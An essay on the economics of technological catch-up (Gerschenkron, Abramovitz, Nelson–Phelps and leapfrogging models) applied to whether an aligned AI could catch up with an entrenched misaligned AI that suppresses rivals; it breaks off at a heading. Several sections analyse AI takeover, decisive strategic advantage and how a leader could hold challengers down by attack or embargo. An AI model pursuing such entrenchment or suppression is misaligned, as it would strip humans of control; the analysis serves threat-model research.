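# How technological latecomers catch up, and whether a challenger could catch up with an AI that suppresses rivals

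## The question and the terms it needs

Technological catch-up is the process by which a country, a firm or a research project that is behind in some technology narrows the distance to whoever is ahead. Economists and historians have studied it mainly in countries, and much of the record is encouraging for those who start late. Germany and Japan industrialized after Britain. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States. Long periods of economic leadership have ended too. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, cite estimates in which Dutch output per person was about half as high again as British output in 1700, and lower than it by 1820. Britain in turn was ahead of the United States in 1870 and about a third behind it in 1950. (The three economists also thought that Japan might be about to overtake the United States,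 which did not happen.)

This record bears on whether an AI system that shares human aims could catch up with an earlier, dominant system whose goals are hostile to human interests. If technological leads usually erode, one might expect the later system to draw level eventually. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has made a similar point about whether a small group could use AI to dominate the world in the first place. In a guest note to KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to one chapter of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he argues that new technologies typically spread through the whole world, or at least through one side in a war. He adds that a small group with a technological advantage will usually still do further research more slowly than everyone else combined.

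This is hard to apply to the second system because most followers in the historical record did not face a leader bent on stopping them. The economic historian Moses Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, found that catching up among the industrial countries was strongest in the quarter-century after the Second World War, when international markets had opened and technology moved more easily across borders. Leaders did harm followers, but often as a side effect of their own success. British factory-made cotton, for example, ruined the Irish linen industry, and jobs in Britain and America drew away Ireland's young men. It is unclear how much of the historical pattern would hold if the leader were an AI that worked to keep its position.

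### Leaders, followers and the frontier

The frontier in a field is the best technology that anyone has at a given time. The leader is the party that holds it, and a follower is any party behind the leader. A latecomer is a follower that starts late. These terms apply to each field separately, so a country can lead in one industry and follow in another.

These terms are also hard to apply because economists usually measure productivity and infer technology from it. In the figures Abramovitz used, Australia in 1870 produced 86 percent more per hour of work than the United States. He declined to call Australia the technological leader because its advantage came mainly from abundant natural resources shared among few people.

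Catch-up means a lasting fall in the gap between follower and leader, even if the gap never closes. Abramovitz explains why being behind can help. When a leader replaces a twenty-year-old machine, it gains twenty years of progress. A follower's twenty-year-old machine may already have been obsolete when it was installed, so replacing it with the best available model brings a larger gain. Such gains are among the "advantages of backwardness," the benefits open to a latecomer because others went first. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron made this idea famous. The gains shrink as the follower modernizes, so this mechanism alone brings a follower closer to the leader but does not carry it past.

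Leapfrogging means passing the leader by adopting the next technology first. Brezis and colleagues offer an economic reason why a leader might let this happen. A new technology is often worse at first than the old one the leader has spent decades perfecting, and the leader's high wages make a poor technology unprofitable. A lagging country has lower wages and less old expertise to give up, so the same technology can be profitable there. In their example, eighteenth-century Holland was doing well from shipping, banking and trade and had little interest in cotton spinning, which the somewhat poorer English took up.

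A follower's ability to use what others have invented depends on its absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, coined the term for a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability rests largely on related knowledge that the firm already has. In one study they cite, students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew another language, Pascal. They believe the same holds for organizations, and that a firm that fails to invest early in a field may be unable to enter it later. Abramovitz used a broader notion for whole countries, "social capability", which includes education, large-scale management and financial institutions. He conceded that no one knows quite what it means or how to measure it. This is a weakness, because it is tempting to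 credit any country that caught up with having had the capability all along.

The last term is the technology ceiling, a point at which the frontier stops moving because little useful technology is left to find. Nobody knows whether one exists or how far off it is. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) points towards one with the conjecture that, if scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, someone will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. Bostrom allows that this could be false, because some capability might be physically possible yet too difficult to reach however long people tried, or a technology within reach might never get developed. The conjecture also concerns what the world as a whole will achieve, so it does not imply that a follower will catch up. It applies only while the work continues, and a hostile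 leader could try to stop a follower's work.

### The level gap and the time lag

There are two measures of how far a follower is behind the leader, and one can grow while the other shrinks. The level gap is how much less capable or productive the follower is than the leader today. The time lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level.

Take two parties that each begin with a capability of 1 and double it every year. The follower starts one year after the leader.

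| Years since the leader started | Leader | Follower | Absolute difference | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 year |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 1 year |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 512 | 1 year |

The time lag never changes, and the leader stays at twice the follower's level, but the absolute difference between them doubles every year. The follower therefore seems to be keeping pace if we look only at the lag, but falling hopelessly behind if we look only at the difference.

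Which measure matters depends on what the capability is for. If the goal is to cross a threshold, such as being able to build a certain weapon, the follower crosses it one year after the leader, however large the difference between them has become. If the two are going to fight, their relative strength at that time matters more, and it depends on the speed of progress as well as the lag. If capability doubled every month instead of every year, a one-year lag would mean a ratio of 4,096 to one.

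If technology had a ceiling of 1,024, the leader would reach it in year ten and the follower in year eleven, closing a gap of 512 in one year. The two would then have equal technology but not necessarily equal power, because the leader might still own most of the factories and land.

### Entrenched AI and decisive strategic advantage

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims people intend it to have, and misaligned if it pursues goals that conflict with those aims. A powerful misaligned system might take control away from humans altogether, which researchers call takeover. Christiano, who takes this idea seriously, still introduced his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* as "a little bit on the crazier end". An entrenched AI is a misaligned AI that already holds a dominant position and acts to keep it.

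A decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a position of superiority sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what qualifies depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. In her summary of Bostrom, KatjaGrace separates the question of whether a project gains such an advantage from the question of whether it then uses it to set up a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems.

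How long a lead would have to be depends on how fast technology advances. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that at several points in the past 300 years, the most powerful state could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. For instance, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. If AI made progress ten to a hundred times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead would equal 30 to 300 years at the old pace. Kokotajlo says that he is no historian and that this is an argument by analogy. The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show that anyone could get so far ahead, and he accepts that no country did so during the Industrial Revolution.

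The definition of an entrenched AI doesn't specify how complete its dominance is. An AI that already controlled everything could prevent any challenger from existing, so the question of catching up is open only if some territory or computers are out of the AI's reach, or if there is a period before it notices a rival. *The polarity problem*, a draft on whether one advanced AI or several would be safer, assumes that every surviving AI will eventually reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's. Even if that is right, a challenger would still have to survive until then.

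### Six conditions for catching up

A follower plausibly needs six things, some more than others.

1. Proof that the thing can be done. A follower that has seen a working example knows that the goal is possible, and finds it easier to justify the expense.
2. Access to knowledge. This can come through publications, trade, foreign investment, hired experts, the leader's own products or spies.
3. Absorptive capacity, without which the knowledge is of little use.
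4. Material inputs, such as ores, energy, machinery and labour. Abramovitz thinks that American industry kept its lead for so long partly because the best path of progress at the time demanded plentiful resources and a huge home market, which most followers lacked.
5. A frontier slow enough to reach. The follower has to cover the leader's past path faster than the leader extends it, unless a ceiling brings the leader to a halt.
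6. Freedom from attack, meaning a period in which the follower can build without anyone seizing or destroying its people, plants or supplies.

These can partly replace one another. A follower with excellent scientists may reinvent what it cannot copy, and one with good spies needs fewer original ideas. Freedom from attack is harder to replace, because an attacker can take away most of the rest by killing the experts or cutting off the ore. The Second World War gives a rough idea of how far destruction can set followers back. Abramovitz calculated that the average productivity gap between the United States and fifteen other industrial countries grew by 39 percent between 1938 and 1950, and the poorer countries suffered more than the richer ones. But that was a general war, in which the United States fought alongside several of those countries, so the figure is little evidence of how well a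 leader can deliberately hold a follower down.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Most of these candidate conditions come from historical theories such as Gerschenkron's. These theories are useful for identifying possible mechanisms but are a poor guide to how much each one matters, because favourable conditions tend to occur together. In Abramovitz's account, the post-war boom happened when large technological gaps coincided with better education and business experience, open markets and heavy investment. The boom alone doesn't show which of these a country could have done without.

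Formal models separate the conditions by assumption. In the model of *Catching Up and Falling Behind* (2012), a developing economy either keeps pace with the technology frontier or sinks to a minimal level that does not depend on the frontier, and policy and starting conditions determine which. This result is proved only for the model's economy and may not hold for a real one. Different assumptions can also lead to the same result. Brezis and colleagues (1993) obtain leapfrogging by assuming that the skills workers gain from experience stay inside each country, whereas in *Leapfrogging cycles in international competition* (2015) leadership alternates if knowledge spills over between countries efficiently enough. A historian therefore cannot infer the mechanism from a change of leader alone. The 1993 model is also of little use for studying suppression, because its leading country can trade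 with the follower but cannot attack it.

Economists can use growth statistics to check whether followers gain on leaders, on average and over long periods. The result depends heavily on which countries they include. Abramovitz warned that his sixteen countries were a biased sample, because all of them had already succeeded in industrializing, and he thought a wider group was unlikely to show the same convergence. Economists also can't infer much about a single unusual follower from an average.

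Natural experiments are better at isolating one condition. When a war or an embargo changes some followers' access to foreign knowledge for reasons unrelated to how promising they were, researchers can compare them with followers whose access stayed the same. The drawback is that each result comes from one place and time.

A case history can show that something is possible and in what order the steps came, but not how often to expect it, especially when people remember the successes and forget the attempts that failed. Cases of deliberate suppression are even harder to interpret because leaders choose whom to attack and may prefer weak targets, so a follower that failed under attack might have failed anyway.

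Measurements of today's AI race cover the technology closest to the one in question, and they give time lags directly, in months. But the companies and countries behind the frontier can still buy or study much of what the leaders make, and nobody is bombing their data centres. The measurements therefore show how fast followers move when the leader mostly lets them. No one has yet observed a follower trying to catch up with an entrenched AI.

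## Gerschenkron's thesis on late industrialization

The best-known theory of how latecomers industrialize comes from Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard, who set it out in a 1952 essay and developed it over the next ten years. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), he argues that Karl Marx was half right when he said that the more industrialized country shows the less developed one its own future. Germany did follow England's path, but Germans could buy machines that the English had first had to invent, and they had to compete with established English factories.

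### Tension and the "great spurt"

In Gerschenkron's account, a backward country faces a tension between what it could gain from industrializing and its existing conditions. The potential gains come from the advantages of backwardness, and they grow as the leading country develops more that is worth borrowing. The obstacles include serfdom, a lack of capital and a shortage of people who know how to run a factory. Once these are overcome, manufacturing may suddenly grow very fast, which Gerschenkron called a "great spurt".

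Gerschenkron expected a spurt rather than a steady climb partly because industries depend on one another. A steelworks needs coal and a railway to carry it, and half a railway is of little use. A country that builds only one of these gets little for its money, so it tends to build either very little or a great deal at once.

Others had made similar arguments before Gerschenkron. The American economist Thorstein Veblen argued in 1915 that Germany had gained by adopting Britain's machine industry ready-made, without the old equipment and habits that held British firms back. *Veblen and the origin of the catching-up hypothesis* traces the idea to him. Leon Trotsky, in his history of the Russian Revolution, wrote of a "privilege of historic backwardness" that lets a country adopt whatever is ready and skip the stages in between. Trotsky thought this kind of development could end in socialist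 revolution, which Gerschenkron wanted to help poor countries avoid.

### Six propositions about backwardness

Gerschenkron eventually condensed the theory into six propositions, which Lin (2016), in *The Latecomer Advantages and Disadvantages*, reproduces from the 1962 book. They concern how a country's industrialization varies with its backwardness at the start. The more backward the country:

1. the more likely it is to begin with a sudden spurt, in which manufacturing output grows fast;
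2. the more it favours large plants and large firms;
3. the more it favours producers' goods, such as steel and machinery, over consumers' goods;
4. the more it holds down what the population consumes;
5. the more it relies on special institutions that supply capital to new industries and guide them, and the more coercive these institutions are;
6. the less its farmers help industry by becoming more productive and buying more of its products.

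Several of these are connected. The best technology available to borrow in the late nineteenth century was often in heavy industry, where efficient plants were large. Backward countries had plenty of poor peasants but few disciplined factory workers, which made machines more attractive than low wages would suggest. To pay for the machines, the population had to consume less. Peasants whose taxes paid for industry had less to spend on its products, so the new factories sold much of their output to one another and to the state.

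Only the first proposition is about speed, and it concerns manufacturing rather than the whole economy. The other five describe the kind of industry a latecomer builds and who pays for it.

### Substitutes for missing prerequisites

Gerschenkron argued that successful latecomers had often lacked the things commonly thought to be prerequisites for industrialization, such as a large stock of private wealth, and had found substitutes for them. His main example was where they got capital and business leadership.

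In Britain, the factories supplied both. Early mills were fairly cheap, and their owners could finance them from private wealth and past profits. By the time Germany industrialized, the plants worth building cost more, and German capital was scarce and scattered among many small owners. Investment banks collected this capital, lent it to industry long-term and helped run the firms. One of the first, the Schaaffhausen bank in Cologne, became a joint-stock company in 1848.

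Russia was too backward for this to work. It had less capital to collect, and people widely distrusted business. Only the state could force industrialization, and in the 1890s it did so by taxing the peasants heavily and building railways, which created demand for iron and machinery. After 1905 banks took over part of the state's role, and Gerschenkron thought Russian industry was coming to resemble Germany's before war and revolution interrupted the process.

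Gerschenkron believed that a very backward country also needed a stronger ideology to overcome its inertia. French bankers had the socialism of Saint-Simon, Germans had nationalism and Russian intellectuals had Marxism.

Like Abramovitz's "social capability", the idea of substitution is hard to refute, because almost anything unusual about a successful latecomer can be called a substitute. To test it fairly, researchers have to specify in advance which substitute a country should have and how much of it.

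### Tests on European data

The first such test was probably Barsby's (1969) *Economic Backwardness and the Characteristics of Development*. He ranked six countries (France, Germany, Denmark, Sweden, Italy and Russia) by their backwardness and checked whether the ranking matched the features of their spurts over the first one or two decades. He left out England because, as the pioneer, it had nobody to borrow from. He could test only three of the six propositions: those on manufacturing growth, producers' goods and agricultural productivity. The data on consumption and plant size were too poor, and he did not try to measure the role of institutions.

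Barsby found that the later a country began its spurt, the larger the share of producers' goods in its manufacturing already was. The rank correlation was 0.94, which for six countries means that the two rankings differ only by one swap of neighbours. He inferred that the later countries had been absorbing modern technology gradually before their rapid growth, rather than borrowing it in one rush. The finding is awkward for Gerschenkron because an emphasis on producers' goods during the spurt could be partly a continuation of what came before.

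The late starters had less manufacturing per person when they began (a correlation of −0.89), so they were more backward in that sense. But six countries is a small sample, and Barsby warned that Gerschenkron might have got quite different results if he had done the study himself.

Good (1973), in *Backwardness and the Role of Banking in Nineteenth-Century European Industrialization*, examined the fifth proposition. If Gerschenkron was right, banks should have mattered most in moderately backward countries. They should have mattered little in England, where industry didn't need their guidance, or in the most backward countries, where only the state was strong enough to start industrialization. Good measured banks' importance by the ratio of their assets to gross national product (GNP) at the start of each industrial spurt and twenty years later.

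| Country | Good's class | Start of spurt | Ratio at start | Ratio 20 years later | Growth of ratio per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | Advanced | 1783 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 2.4% |
| France | Moderately backward | 1829 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 2.0% |
| Belgium | Moderately backward | 1833 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 4.8% |
| Germany | Moderately backward | 1850 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 6.3% |
| Denmark | Extremely backward | 1870 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 1.1% |
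| Sweden | Extremely backward | 1880 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.0% |
| Russia | Extremely backward | 1884 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 1.3% |
| Italy | Extremely backward | 1896 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 2.5% |

The growth rates fit the prediction, except in France, but the levels of banking contradict it. Twenty years into its spurt, Germany had less banking relative to its economy than England or any country in the "extremely backward" group, including Russia.

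Good offers the simpler explanation that banking spread gradually across Europe during the nineteenth century, whether or not a country was industrializing. Germany and Belgium started their spurts early, before they had many banks, and their banks then grew fast to meet demand. Russia and Sweden started after banking had reached them. On this view, the rapid growth of German banks could be a result of industrialization rather than a cause. The 1913 ratios support this explanation, since Germany (0.42), England (0.46) and Russia (0.52) were by then close together despite their very different levels of development.

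Good also suggests that the proposition could still hold if German banks mattered for the quality of their guidance to firms rather than for their size. That may well be true, but data on bank assets can't settle it. Someone would have to find out who made the important decisions in German companies and compare that with companies elsewhere.

Russia raises a different difficulty, because a spurt in manufacturing need not bring a country much closer to the leader. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2006) reprints estimates by two economic historians, Paul Bairoch for industry and Angus Maddison for total output. In Bairoch's figures, Russian industrial output per person rose from about 13 percent of the British level in 1860 to 17 percent in 1913, while Germany's rose from 23 to 74 percent. In Maddison's, Russia's total output per person was 32 percent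 of Britain's in 1870, 27 percent in 1900 and 30 percent in 1913. So Russia, the best example of a state-led spurt, had made almost no lasting progress in closing the gap with Britain by the start of the First World War. It had perhaps thirty years at most, with a revolution in the middle, so these figures can't show how far it would have got in peace.

Similar policies were used much more widely after the Second World War, when many poor countries tried to build heavy industry behind trade barriers, with the state directing capital. Lin notes the resemblance to Gerschenkron's most backward countries and reports that growth was typically fast at first, followed by long stagnation and frequent crises. Lin is not neutral, since he advocates a different development strategy, but his account still suggests that starting a growth spurt may be easier than sustaining growth afterward.

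The theory has survived these problems. Much of the research it inspired over a quarter of a century was highly critical, but no alternative replaced it, according to Good in *Austria-Hungary*. Fishlow (2003), a former student of Gerschenkron, calls the approach brilliant and original in his retrospective, *Alexander Gerschenkron*, but thinks it pays too little attention to the classes and interests competing to control the state, and to the many countries whose development failed.

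### The difficulty of measuring backwardness

All of these tests need a measure of how backward a country was before its spurt, and Gerschenkron never supplied one. *Gerschenkron's Theory of Economics Backwardness*, a set of lecture notes, observes that he did not clearly define the term. He doubted that income per person, the obvious candidate, was suitable. Nineteenth-century income figures are also unreliable, and a high income may reflect natural resources rather than technology, as in Australia.

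Barsby tried two measures of backwardness. One combined income per person with the share of workers in agriculture, taking England as the standard. The other counted a country as more backward the later its spurt came. The two gave nearly the same ranking, so Good felt able to use lateness alone.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A country has a date for its spurt only if it had one, which is why Good excluded Austria. A ranking by lateness therefore leaves out every country that stayed backward. The sample has the same bias as Abramovitz's sixteen countries, so it can't show whether backwardness makes a spurt more likely. The dates also come largely from looking for a sudden rise in manufacturing growth, so using them to test whether industrialization begins with such a rise is somewhat circular. Even for France, Barsby was unsure that there had been a spurt.

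Grouping countries by lateness also has the odd result of putting Denmark and Sweden in the same class as Russia. Bank assets in Denmark were already 30 percent of GNP when its spurt began, six times the German ratio at the same stage. If Denmark was not really more backward than Germany, its figures are evidence neither for nor against Gerschenkron's proposition about banks.

### Rulers who block new technology

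Gerschenkron's theory has a gap between the tension and the spurt. Somebody has to act on the tension, and in the most backward countries that is supposed to be the state. Acemoglu and Robinson ask why a state would want to. Industry creates rich businessmen and crowded working-class districts, and either can threaten the people in power. A ruler may prefer a large share of a poor country to the risk of losing everything in a richer one, which they call the political replacement effect.

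In their model, a new technology multiplies output by α, a number greater than 1. The ruler taxes output, and can adopt the technology or block it. Citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler, which is costly for them. The ruler's built-in advantage over rivals is μ. Without new technology the advantage is larger, γ times μ, because nothing has disturbed the existing order. The chance of keeping power is then:

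- ½ + μ for a ruler who adopts;
- ½ + γμ − (α − 1) for a ruler who blocks, where the last term reflects the citizens' wish for the growth they are missing.

Neither chance can go below 0 or above 1. In the basic model, the value of each choice to the ruler is proportional to output times the chance of keeping power. Suppose the technology raises output by a tenth (α = 1.1) and γ is 2. Setting present output at 1 gives the following results.

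| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of keeping power: adopt | Chance of keeping power: block | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopt |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | Block |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopt |

A ruler with no advantage over rivals adopts the technology because the citizens would otherwise be likely to choose someone who will. A completely secure ruler adopts it because it poses no threat to their power. A ruler who is fairly safe but could still lose power blocks it. Blocking is also more likely when the ruler has a lot to lose, such as income from land worked by serfs, and when workers have little education, since the gains from industry are then smaller.

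A foreign threat can change this calculation. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a country with worse technology is more likely to be invaded, and that an invasion removes the ruler. Suppose the middle ruler in the table has a 67 percent chance of escaping invasion after blocking and a 73 percent chance after adopting. The value of blocking falls to about 0.53 and the value of adopting to about 0.56, so the ruler now adopts.

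Acemoglu and Robinson then apply the model to the nineteenth century. Russia built only one railway line under Nicholas I, who reigned from 1825 to 1855, because the government feared what mobile workers and a more educated population might do. After Russia lost the Crimean War, Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, built railways on a large scale and freed the serfs. In Austria, Emperor Francis I refused to allow a steam railway for fear it would bring revolution. The British landed aristocracy felt secure enough to let industry grow, as did Prussian landowners after about 1850. Acemoglu and Robinson explain Japan's turn to industry after an American fleet arrived in 1853 as another response to foreign threat.

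These cases are good evidence that some rulers blocked technology out of fear, but weaker evidence that rulers of middling security do so most. Prussian landowners opposed industry in the first half of the century and accepted it in the second. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the change largely to an alliance with industrialists that made the landowners more secure. That is plausible, but they have no separate measure of security, so their theory has much the same problem as Gerschenkron's did with backwardness. They call their historical interpretations speculative and say that proper statistical tests are still needed.

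The political argument does show that backwardness can't explain when a spurt will come. Russia was just as backward under Nicholas I as in the decade after him, and the leading country's technology was already available to borrow. For thirty years the main obstacle was the state, which in Gerschenkron's theory was supposed to substitute for missing capital and enterprise. The two theories are compatible if Gerschenkron's describes how a government industrializes once it is determined to, and Acemoglu and Robinson's describes when it becomes determined. Gerschenkron later came close to this view in lectures published in 1970, where he said that the Austrian state had come to see railways as carriers of revolution and had then become an obstacle to the country's development.

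### The role of the leader

For Gerschenkron, backwardness creates an opportunity to catch up but is not enough by itself. A country may waste that opportunity for generations, and most backward countries in the twentieth century fell further behind. In a school essay, *How far can Gerschenkron's theory of Economic Backwardness be applied to non-European*, Gardiner (2022) reports that five years after the book appeared, Gerschenkron advised against extending his propositions beyond Europe because societies, politics, resources and the available technology differed too much.

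Gerschenkron also had little to say about leaders that try to stop a follower. In his theory, latecomers get machines, loans and skilled workers from the advanced countries. Before 1914, Russia was borrowing heavily from France and buying much of its machinery from Germany, which it then fought in the First World War. If the leaders had refused to sell, Russians could still have learned something from publications and samples of foreign machines, but they would have lost much of the benefit of starting late.

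The typical latecomer's strategy might even be a handicap under attack. A few very large plants are easier to find and destroy than many small workshops, and a programme that depends on one ministry or a handful of banks is easier to disrupt. A population already consuming as little as possible has less to spare for rebuilding.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a foreign threat encourages rulers to modernize because modernizing makes an invasion less likely. If the leading country instead attacked followers because they were modernizing, a ruler who feared attack would have one more reason to keep railways out.

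## Models of how a gap closes or widens

Gerschenkron thought that the further behind a country was, the more it could gain by borrowing technology, but he had no formula for how fast it would catch up or how close it would get to the leader. Economists have since proposed several, which differ mainly in how much a follower benefits from being very far behind. That assumption can determine whether the gap closes, settles at some size or keeps growing.

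### Learning in proportion to the gap

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, developed a model that many later economists built on. They were mainly interested in education. American farmers with more schooling tended to adopt new methods earlier, and Nelson and Phelps thought this was because they could better judge which of the ideas in the farm journals would pay. A farmer who couldn't judge was wise to wait until his neighbours had succeeded. (They admitted that part of the pattern might come from prosperous, progressive families who could afford schooling.)

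In their simplest version, a follower is always a fixed number of years behind the frontier, and more education makes that number smaller. They were not satisfied with this, because a follower ought to move faster when it has more profitable techniques left to adopt. In the version they preferred, the follower closes a fixed share of the gap each year:

yearly increase in A = f × (T − A)

Here A is the follower's technology, T is the frontier, and f is a number that rises with education and roughly measures absorptive capacity. The frontier grows at a steady rate g, whatever the follower does.

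Suppose the frontier is at 100 and a follower closes a fraction f = 0.10 of its gap each year. A follower at 50 gains 5 points in a year, or 10 percent. A follower at 90 gains only 1 point, or about 1 percent. The follower that is further behind grows faster, which is the advantage of backwardness in its simplest mathematical form.

To find where the process ends, divide both sides by A. The follower's growth rate is then f × (T/A − 1). If this is higher than g, the follower gains on the frontier, which leaves it less to copy and slows it down. If it is lower than g, the follower falls further behind and has more to copy. The gap settles where the two growth rates are equal:

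A/T = f / (f + g)

With f = 0.10 and g = 0.02, the follower ends up at 0.10/0.12, or 83 percent of the frontier, wherever it starts. A follower that started at 10 percent would be at about 61 percent after ten years and 77 percent after twenty. The time lag is the number of years the frontier took to grow from A to T, which is ln(T/A)/g. In the long run, this is ln(1.2)/0.02, or about 9 years.

If the frontier grows by 20 percent a year instead, the follower settles at only 33 percent of the frontier but is about 5.5 years behind it. So a faster frontier widens the level gap but shortens the time lag. A follower at a third of the frontier has so much to copy that it can also grow by 20 percent a year, and at that speed it soon reaches the leader's earlier level. It would get each invention sooner after the leader than it would with a slower frontier, but it would be much weaker in a fight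 with the leader.

Nelson and Phelps also noted that if the frontier stops moving, the gap shrinks towards zero for any follower that can learn at all, although this may take a very long time. With f = 0.01, closing half the gap takes about 69 years.

They called their models "excessively simple" and gave no values for f, so all of these numbers are only illustrative.

### Adding suppression

In this model, a follower never loses what it has learned. The following extension is not from Nelson and Phelps. It is a simple illustration, with invented numbers, of what suppression could do. Suppose that the leader destroys a share d of the follower's technology each year, for example by wrecking its plants and seizing its equipment. Then:

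yearly increase in A = f × (T − A) − d × A

and the gap settles at:

A/T = f / (f + g + d)

The table keeps f at 0.10 throughout.

| Frontier growth (g) | Share destroyed each year (d) | Follower's level relative to the frontier | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.83 | 9 years |
| 20% | 0 | 0.33 | 5.5 years |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | None |
| 2% | 20% | 0.31 | 58 years |
| 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 8 years |
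| 0 | 20% | 0.33 | Grows by a year every year |

When the frontier advances slowly, suppression increases the follower's lag from 9 years to 58, because the follower spends most of its effort replacing what it has lost. To get back to 83 percent of the frontier under this level of attack, it would have to learn eleven times as fast. When the frontier advances quickly, suppression adds less than three years to the lag but leaves the follower with only a fifth of the leader's capability.

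In the last row, the frontier has stopped advancing, but the follower remains at a third of its level for as long as the attacks continue. A challenger that waits for the leader to run out of things to discover would therefore reach parity only if the suppression ended. It would then recover fairly quickly by historical standards, going from 33 to 90 percent of the frontier in about 19 years.

Suppression that only blocks learning delays the follower, whereas continuing destruction keeps it behind permanently. Suppose that the leader halves f to 0.05 with an embargo and destroys nothing. With g at 2 percent, the follower settles at 71 percent of the frontier instead of 83. If the frontier stops advancing, the follower still reaches parity eventually. But the delay could be fatal if the leader used it to prepare an attack.

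Several important things are missing from the formula:

- A real leader would probably not attack at a constant rate. It might ignore a weak follower and attack harder as the follower got closer, which could hold the follower at whatever level the leader was willing to tolerate.
- Knowledge is harder to destroy than machines. A country that loses a factory may still have the drawings and the engineers, so d could be much lower for knowledge than for equipment.
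- An attack can also reduce f, for instance by killing the people who understand the technology.
- The follower's technology never falls to zero in the formula, so the leader can't eliminate it. In reality, the leader might destroy the whole project at once.
- Suppression costs the leader nothing and doesn't slow the frontier.
- The follower cannot hide, and it cannot invent anything that the leader lacks.

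The first, third and fourth omissions make the formula too optimistic for the follower, and the others mostly make it too pessimistic. The formula is useful for separating the effects of a ceiling from the effects of peace, but not for estimating anyone's chances.

### Followers that fall behind forever

In Nelson and Phelps's model, no follower falls behind forever, because the benefit of being behind grows without limit as the gap widens. A follower at 1 percent of the frontier, with f at 0.10, would grow by 990 percent a year. This is hard to believe, since very backward countries often lack the skills and equipment to use the best technology.

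In *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (2002), Benhabib and Spiegel examined an alternative model in which this benefit has an upper limit. The follower's growth rate from copying is c × (1 − A/T), where A is the follower's technology level, T is the frontier's, and c rises with education. The follower may also grow through its own innovation. If c is 0.10, a follower at 1 percent of the frontier grows by 9.9 percent a year from copying, and copying can never add more than 10 percent.

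For a follower that invents nothing itself, the two models give similar results when the frontier grows slowly. With 2 percent frontier growth, the follower settles at 80 percent of the frontier in Benhabib and Spiegel's model and at 83 percent in Nelson and Phelps's. But with 20 percent growth, Nelson and Phelps's follower settles at a third of the frontier, while Benhabib and Spiegel's can never grow fast enough to keep up, and its level relative to the frontier falls towards zero.

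In this model, a follower whose copying and innovation can together outpace the frontier will eventually settle at a stable gap, however far behind it starts. A follower without enough skill to do this will fall behind even if it starts close. The initial distance still matters in practice if a country that is far behind also has poor schools, as is often the case.

The same illustrative suppression is also much more damaging here. If the leader destroys 20 percent of the follower's technology a year and copying can add at most 10 percent, the follower's technology shrinks towards zero, even after the frontier has stopped advancing. The one-third share it kept in the earlier example depended on assuming that learning gets faster without limit as the gap widens.

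Benhabib and Spiegel tested which assumption fits better using data on total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, in 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. Their estimates favoured the version with a limit, although the evidence against the unlimited version was significant only at the 10 percent level. They estimated that to keep up with American TFP growth, a country needed its adults over 25 to have averaged 1.78 years of schooling in 1960. Of the 27 countries below this threshold, 22 fell further behind the United States over the next 35 years.

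That is less impressive than it sounds because they estimated the threshold from the same growth figures. The result also depends on their choice of equation. When they allowed for some productivity growth unrelated to education, their estimates no longer implied a usable threshold. More encouragingly, countries can rise above the threshold by educating people. By 1995 the estimated threshold had risen to 1.95 years of schooling, but only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

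### How a leader can lose its place

In both models, the frontier moves by itself and the follower can at best come close to it. The leapfrogging model of Brezis and colleagues explains how a follower could get ahead.

The model has two countries, Britain and America, with equal numbers of workers. Both produce food equally well. Each gets better at manufacturing the more it has already made, though the improvement shrinks with each additional unit. Britain starts with a large lead in manufacturing, so it makes all the manufactures while America grows food. Only British workers therefore get practice at manufacturing, and Britain's lead keeps growing. Without new technology, Britain would stay ahead permanently.

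Then someone invents a better technology, in which neither country has any experience. Suppose that people spend 60 percent of their income on manufactures. In the model, this makes British wages 1.5 times as high as American ones (0.6 divided by 0.4). Suppose also that the new technology is at first only 80 percent as productive as the one that Britain has mastered. British firms reject it because it would raise their costs. American firms adopt it because, at their lower wages, it is profitable if it is more than two-thirds as productive as the British technology. America then gains experience in the new technology and overtakes Britain if the technology's productivity rises far enough.

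Brezis and colleagues add that this can happen only if experience with the old technology is not much help with the new one.

An important reason is that no single British firm would benefit from switching early. Each firm learns from the experience of the whole country, so each waits for others to struggle with the new technology first, and nobody switches. Brezis and colleagues point out that a well-informed government could avoid this by subsidizing the new technology.

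This weakens the hope that an entrenched AI would be leapfrogged in the same way. An AI that controlled an economy and planned ahead could accept a few unproductive years itself, or run the old and new technologies side by side. It might still overlook a technology altogether, but the cause would be a mistake about what was possible, not the conflict between private and national interests in the model. The leader would also have to leave a challenger alone while the challenger was still bad at the new technology.

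### Hoarded ideas

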